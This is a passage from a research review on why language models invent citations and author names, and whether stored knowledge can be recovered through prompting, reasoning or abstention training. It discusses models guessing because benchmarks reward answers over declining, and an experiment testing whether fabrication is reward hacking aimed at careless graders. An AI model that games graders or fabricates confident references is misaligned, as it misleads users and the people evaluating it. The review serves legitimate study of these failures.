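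Names in references take many forms, so this could matter a good deal. If it does, a prompt that fixes the form of the name, such as surname first, should recover some correct authors that the model would otherwise miss. But this can explain only errors in which the right author was already a strong candidate. For obscure papers, the model may still choose a more common name, whatever form the right one takes.

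A model can also choose a competing wrong answer when it has every fact it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and separately asked for the fact that rules out the wrong one and the fact that supports the right one. A configuration of Claude labelled "Claude-low" got both facts right in 76.34% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those. These cases made up 60.66% of all its errors. The figures imply that it chose wrongly about 40% of the time when it missed at least one fact, so having both facts made the right choice more likely but did not guarantee it.

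Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed the ImageNet paper to Andrej Karpathy, but it might have named the true authors if asked who wrote that paper. The correct names may therefore have been stored in the model without reaching the output.

### Early commitment to a title or a name

The order in which a model writes a reference's fields determines which mistakes it can still avoid. If it writes the title first and invents it, there are no correct authors to recall, and the later fields can be plausible but not correct. If it writes the authors first, as in most citation styles, it may start with a real researcher. When it then can't recall one of that researcher's papers, the names already written make it more likely to invent a title on the researcher's usual subject.

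In both cases the model might have produced a correct reference if it had started differently, but only the first wrong choice, not the wrong fields that follow it, bears on whether a stored fact failed to reach the output. The closest evidence so far on whether field order matters is that Chen and colleagues found similar error rates for APA, IEEE and Vancouver. But all three styles put the authors first, so the comparison can't show whether order matters. Asking for the same references with the title first and then with the authors first would show whether errors move to whichever field comes second.

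### The reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers without assuming that the model has stored the right ones. Their argument has two parts, and the first concerns the base model, before post-training.

A base model learns to imitate the statistical distribution of its training text. Researchers have proved that its error rate will be at least about twice the rate at which its own probabilities fail to separate valid statements from false ones. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small if false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. For facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, the expected error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

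The number of facts seen only once is used to estimate how many facts are missing altogether, by a method due to Alan Turing, though the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. If many papers appear only once in a collection of text, many others probably don't appear in it at all. So these errors come mostly from missing information, which no change of prompt would recover. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), opens with invented article titles as its example. Author lists fit the theory less well than birthdays do, because a title narrows the range of likely authors.

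The second part explains why post-training doesn't teach models to decline instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming a paper's authors correctly. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0, so a model tuned to do well on such tests should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way, and the other could give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

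They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is:

score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, so declining is better.

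The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any model's behaviour it causes. It also doesn't show whether a model can estimate p. Zhong and colleagues found that hidden states carry a signal of how well known a paper is, so models seem to have some of the information they would need.

### How models fail to decline

A model may encode that a question has no answer and still give one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its top score among tokens that would begin an answer with its top score among tokens that would begin a refusal such as "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

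The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.811. But it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of the components they examined, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers promoted answering, and those in later layers countered this effect, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

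When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the first group tenfold, the models almost never declined a question they should have answered. But amplifying the second group even a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models tried to answer. A separate classifier that read the whole set of components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. The components therefore held information that the models did not combine well.

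The questions either had no definite answer or came without a document needed to answer them, so none of this concerns a stored fact that the model failed to express. The closest equivalent for references would be a request for a paper on a subject that nobody has studied.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they could have declined. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

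This guessing rate comes from general factual questions, not references. It measures how often a model guesses among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so it can differ between models that give the same number of false answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on six of the other ten has a guessing rate of 60%. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses on six of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, though it also gives six false answers. The rate also doesn't show how many of the wrong guesses were on questions whose answers the model had stored.

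### What post-training does to citations

Naboulsi tested how post-training affects references in the same project as the probe described earlier. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third for works that don't exist. Twelve open checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) answered every question under four prompts. The checkpoints came from three series, each running from a base model to a finished assistant. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation.

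For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. Most of the increase came in the first stage, when a model learns from example answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or verifiably correct answers, added comparatively little.

The base models rarely cited anything. One of them, OLMo-2, included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version. Much of the rise could therefore reflect models learning to cite at all. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the increase for obscure works was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

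The second experiment changed only the prompt given to each model. Asking for at least two citations had opposite effects on base and post-trained models.

| | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. With fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. The fabrication rate of the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, like those of post-trained models, so fabrication does not fall in every base model. A longer answer has more room for false citations, so Naboulsi also asked for long answers without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points less often with that prompt than when asked for citations, or 12.6 points less often before a later correction to the labels.

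In another prompt, the models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve checkpoints, 31.9% of answers to this prompt included a citation, compared with 67.7% for the neutral one. The models could evidently withhold citations when the instructions favoured doing so.

Naboulsi tested whether fabrication is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal. A grader who doesn't check sources will rate a false citation as highly as a true one. Naboulsi predicted that if post-training had taught models to exploit this, fabrication would have risen most for obscure works, where a real answer exists but is hard to recall. Instead, with twelve checkpoints, fabrication rose about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones, and with fifteen it rose slightly less steeply. The second null result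 is stronger evidence, because fifteen checkpoints gave an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with only 73% for twelve.

A further experiment showed that a careless grader would favour the post-trained models. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, without any information about which ones were real. It scored the finished OLMo-2 model's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. This fell to 51.6% among pairs with the same number of citations, so the classifier was mainly giving higher scores to answers with more citations.

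This evidence does not establish that rewards caused the fabrication. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply two citations will invent them if it doesn't have two to give. Naboulsi acknowledges that this would explain the same results, and that only an experiment that changed the reward during training could distinguish the two explanations. Most of the rise came before the stages that use rewards, which makes instruction-following the somewhat more likely explanation, at least in these models.

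The exact rates are uncertain too. Another language model labelled most of the citations. One person checked a sample by hand and found that about a fifth of the citations it had labelled fabricated were real.

### Which explanations require a stored reference?

The explanations differ in what must already be in the model's weights.

| Explanation | Must the right answer be stored? | What it predicts for references |
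|---|---|---|
| Storage tied to context | Yes | The right authors appear when the prompt resembles the original text |
| Learning in one direction | Yes, in the other direction | Naming the title from the authors works when the reverse fails |
| Competition between names or wordings | Yes, at least weakly | The right name has raised probability but loses to another |
| Early commitment to an invented title | No | Fields after the title have no correct value |
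| Reward for guessing, or compliance with a request | No | Models invent references even for works that don't exist |

The last explanation, pressure to answer, covers the most cases because any model that gives a false reference has also failed to decline. This is true whether the model has stored the right authors or has never seen the paper. Evidence of pressure to answer therefore doesn't count against latent knowledge, and a single error can involve both.

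Missing knowledge and failed recall call for different remedies. Training a model to decline would remove false references of every kind, but it would also hide any correct ones that the model had stored and failed to recall. Better access would raise the number of correct references, but only for works that the model has stored. In Naboulsi's test, models readily fabricated answers to unanswerable questions, where there was nothing to recall, so we can't infer from a high fabrication rate how much a model has stored.

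## Can prompting, sampling or reasoning bring out the right reference?

If a different way of asking gets a model to write the correct reference, with its weights unchanged and no document or hint provided, the information must have been available in the model. This is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score or a probe's ranking, because the model has to produce the answer itself. Experiments still need to control for luck, since a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right.

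A prompt can also make a list of references more accurate without bringing out any new knowledge. Suppose a model writes ten references and four are correct. If a new prompt leads it to write only five, and four are correct, accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%, but only because the model left out five false references. If it instead writes ten and six are correct, it has produced two more correct references.

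Only an increase in correct references is evidence of latent knowledge, and even an increase can mislead if the model has switched to citing more famous works.

### Correct answers among the top-ranked tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for correct answers just below a model's first choice. They asked nine open models short questions based on DBpedia (a database derived from Wikipedia), IMDB (films) and GoodReads (books). They then checked whether any of the k tokens that the model ranked highest matched the right answer:

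Hits@k = questions with a match among the top k tokens / all questions

For LLaMA3-8B on DBpedia, they report 17.2% for the first choice and 57.9% for the top five, and conclude that the model stores far more than its answers show. The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the top five: 48.3% for the most popular tenth of subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the least popular. The closest figure to 57.9% is 57.8%, for the larger LLaMA3-70B.

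The matching rule inflates all these numbers. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Johnson" would match "Watson". Chance matches become more common as k grows, and with k = 100, LLaMA3-8B scored 90.5% on the most popular DBpedia subjects. On the most popular books, it scored 67.8%, while LLaMA3-70B scored only 44.2%. Chance matches are at least as likely an explanation for such results as the one Tao and colleagues give, that larger models don't necessarily remember more. Comparing the same tokens with the answers to other questions would show how common chance matches are, but Tao and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

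Even a genuine match may be a guess. In the paper's opening example, a model gives Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also assigns Olympia a high probability. A model that had learned the state's cities, but not which one was the capital, might rank both highly. Similarly, "John" and "David" will be among the most likely first tokens of an author's name for many papers, and will sometimes be right. A high rank is evidence that the model has learned who wrote a paper only if the name ranks higher for that title than for similar titles by other people.

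The study's decoding method is a better test because the model has to complete the answer. The prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model began to say "unsure", the researchers removed that token from the candidates, along with blanks, stop words and very short tokens. They then added the most likely remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of correct DBpedia answers before and after this change.

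| Model | Most popular subjects | Least popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 9.8 → 13.6 | 5.1 → 7.6 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 11.2 → 23.0 | 6.0 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3 → 20.1 | 9.0 → 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 → 16.7 | 7.5 → 7.9 |

The method brings out some correct answers, but far fewer than the rise from 17.2% to 57.9% suggests, and it also produces many wrong ones. On DBpedia, more than half of LLaMA3-8B's responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. If the method turned all of these into answers, fewer than one in thirteen of the new answers was right, because the share of correct answers rose by only 3.8 percentage points. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a way to measure hidden answers, not as something to deploy, and they did not test it on references.

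### Reasoning before a short factual answer

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps with mathematics, but a question such as who wrote a book has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), several of the researchers behind the study of hidden knowledge tested whether reasoning helps with such questions anyway. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference in its answers must come from the reasoning.

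Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. A quarter of the EntityQuestions sample had the form "Who is the author of [X]?" The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap between results with and without reasoning often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, extra attempts without reasoning should have closed the gap.

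In their study of Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when reasoning was on. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning helped models score well across 100 attempts by making their guesses more varied.

Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real reasoning it was 27.9% and 56.9%, though on slightly smaller sets of questions, so the filler accounts for most of the gain on single attempts. Writing the sentence only once helped less than repeating it. On SimpleQA-Verified,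 the benefit shrank when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning also mattered over many attempts. The researchers extracted the facts Gemini had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave Gemini the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of reasoning's improvement in pass@k, while filler of the same length did worse. In one case, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but it could after listing the first nine.

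The same process can also lead to wrong answers, because the model may invent the facts it lists. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A model that lists related papers to recall a paper's authors could therefore reach the right name, or it could invent a related paper and take the wrong name from it.

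Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But the checker used web search, and a system with web search could look up the reference instead.

Calderon and colleagues give the best evidence that reasoning retrieves stored facts. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It led to correct answers for at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which roughly indicates how often reasoning succeeds through inference or luck. The comparison is imperfect because facts that a model hasn't encoded may also be harder to infer.

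Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 for the most-viewed. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which almost closed the gap between the two types. Both results are encouraging for references, since most papers are obscure and recalling a paper's authors from its title reverses the order in a bibliography.

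Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning similarly helps with trivia questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 45.2% right when they forced it to skip its reasoning and 60.1% when they let it reason. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2%. Across four models and two sets of questions, the phrase added only 0.8 points on average. Skipping the reasoning is unusual for a model trained to use it, so the 14.9-point gap between the first two scores may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

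### Reasoning and sampling on references

None of these experiments used references to papers. *Thinking to Recall* comes closest because it includes questions about authors, but it combines those results with results for spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Other tests did use references, and their results are less encouraging.

DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, but in the recall test by Zhong and colleagues it did no better than GPT-4o on either the most-cited or the least-cited papers, and both models failed almost completely on the least-cited ones. Because the two models differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't show how well DeepSeek-R1 would have done without reasoning. It does show that reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can recall who wrote an obscure paper, and the model may not have stored the names at all.

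*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Hunyuan. Asking the models to reason step by step had no consistent effect, which *GhostCite* takes as a sign that they lack the bibliographic knowledge. But online search had no consistent effect either, even though it can supply references that a model doesn't know. The models may have used both aids poorly, so the step-by-step result is weak evidence about what they had stored.

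Chen and colleagues found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mostly recall references less accurately than their ordinary versions do. The table gives the percentage of correct fields in lists of fifteen references.

| Field | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14B reasoning version | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32B reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.1 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
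| Title | 29.1 | 10.9 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| Year | 27.4 | 21.5 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Venue | 23.0 | 12.5 | 38.6 | 29.2 |
| DOI | 20.0 | 6.4 | 53.5 | 18.8 |
| Every field | 2.9 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Chen and colleagues write that the 32B reasoning version did worse on every field, but their figures show that it did slightly better on authors. Its lead on authors was larger in lists of five references, at 19.8% to 16.0%. They suggest that this kind of training improves reasoning but weakens the model's memory for facts.

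This doesn't contradict the benefit of reasoning on short questions, because *Thinking to Recall* switched reasoning on and off in one model, while Chen and colleagues compared models with different weights. Chen and colleagues also required their models to write references in a fixed data format. If that format applied from the first token, the reasoning versions couldn't reason before answering.

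To test this directly, researchers could ask one model who wrote each paper in a set, both with reasoning on and with it off. Papers published after the model's training would control for guessing. Qwen3-32B would suit this test because it has both modes and Zhong and colleagues have already run it on their set of titles.

Sampling several lists can also bring out more correct references. In Naser's test, more than a quarter of the references that appeared in only one of three runs were real. Merging the three lists therefore adds some real works that a single run would have missed, along with about five unmatched references for every two real ones.

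### The wording of the request

More forceful wording seems to do little for author recall. Zhong and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 emotional and authoritative versions of their prompt for 1,004 papers. The correlation between citations and errors hardly changed, going from −0.450 to −0.474 with either version. The model still tended to make more errors on less-cited papers, but the correlation doesn't show whether average accuracy rose or fell.

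Prompts can make references worse. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, the confirmed share of GPT-4o's citations fell from 23.5% to 1.9% when the prompt limited the publication years it could cite. The models kept to the requested years and formatted the references properly, but most of the works could not be found. The true decline is uncertain because the automatic check could neither confirm nor refute 36–61% of citations in nearly all conditions. About half of those unresolved citations were fabricated.

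The date limit excluded many of the works GPT-4o would otherwise have cited, and it may have stored few others that qualified. So the drop doesn't mean that GPT-4o lost access to references it had stored.

### Self-rating as a filter

A model can also improve a list by leaving out references that it judges likely to be false. An internet forum user described trying this on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bibliography with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Claude began to invent articles at around the 70th entry. When asked to rate how likely each entry was to be invented, it gave real ones 1 or 2 out of 10 and false ones 3 to 5. The user then told it to predict each entry's rating before listing it and omit any that would score 3 or more. The user estimated that this reduced the number of invented entries to about a tenth.

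This is an anecdote about one author whose publications are widely listed online. The user didn't report how many real articles the filter removed. The false entries came late in the list, so their position may partly explain their ratings. A commenter in the same discussion said the method failed for an obscure quotation from a novel, because the model confidently attributed the quotation to more popular books.

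The controlled tests by Agrawal and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues measured a similar judgment, but only on references that had already been written. Filtering by these judgments would have removed roughly a third or more of the correct references for GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, and a much smaller share for Claude Opus 4.7.

Asking the model for a rating in advance could work in principle, because its hidden states carry information about a paper's fame before it names an author. But a model that relies on fame will mostly discard obscure works, including those it remembers correctly.

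### Permission to decline

Naboulsi tested how permission to abstain affects references by giving the same model different prompts. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers that cited anything fell by about half. The share with a fabricated citation fell further, from 29.4% to 8.2% for obscure real works and from 55.0% to 13.9% for works that don't exist.

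These are reductions of about 72% and 75%, while answers with citations fell by 53% overall. Dropping citations at random should have reduced fabrication by about 53% too, so the models seem to have been somewhat selective. But they may only have recognised which questions were hard, without distinguishing true citations from false ones on those questions.

Naboulsi's measure counts an answer without citations as free of fabrication, so a model that never cited anything would get a perfect score. The measure therefore doesn't show how many correct references the models withheld.

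The decoding experiment by Tao and colleagues gives some idea of how many correct answers are lost on short questions when a model is allowed to decline. LLaMA3-70B answered 11.2% of questions about popular DBpedia subjects correctly when it could say "unsure", and 23.0% when the researchers blocked that reply. It therefore lost about half of the correct answers it could give when it was allowed to decline. The loss from the same instruction can evidently vary a great deal between models, since Mistral-7B lost almost none.

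### Training to decline and training to recall

Training can make a model decline to answer more reliably than a prompt does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that also rewards a model for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards for this reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

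A larger reward for declining makes a model withhold more correct answers, because it raises the confidence the model needs before answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and declining 0.3. A model that maximises its score should answer only when its chance of being right is above 30%. If it has a 10% chance of listing the right authors for each of 100 obscure papers, it will decline every time. That avoids about 90 wrong author lists but also loses about 10 correct ones.

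Another option is to leave the model unchanged and use a separate score to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this approach with training the model to abstain. With a separate score, a user who wants more references can lower the threshold without retraining.

The paper's experiments concern short factual answers, not references. According to the paper, a test may mark a valid answer wrong because its list of accepted forms omits that answer. Author names have many valid forms, so a filter trained on labels from such a test could learn to reject correct references.

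Ma and Hewitt instead trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall more, rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions and letting it develop its own reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a set of real Google searches. Because the training changed the weights, these gains are weaker evidence of stored knowledge than gains from a new prompt would be. But the test questions differed from the training questions, so the model had probably become better at using what it already stored.

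On SimpleQA, where the facts are harder, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the method would do little for obscure papers. The trained model's reasoning also did not look clearly better, and Ma and Hewitt say it sometimes seemed just to guess more accurately. Their reward gave zero for both declining to answer and answering wrongly, so a model trained this way on authorship questions would learn to name someone for every paper, including papers that don't exist.
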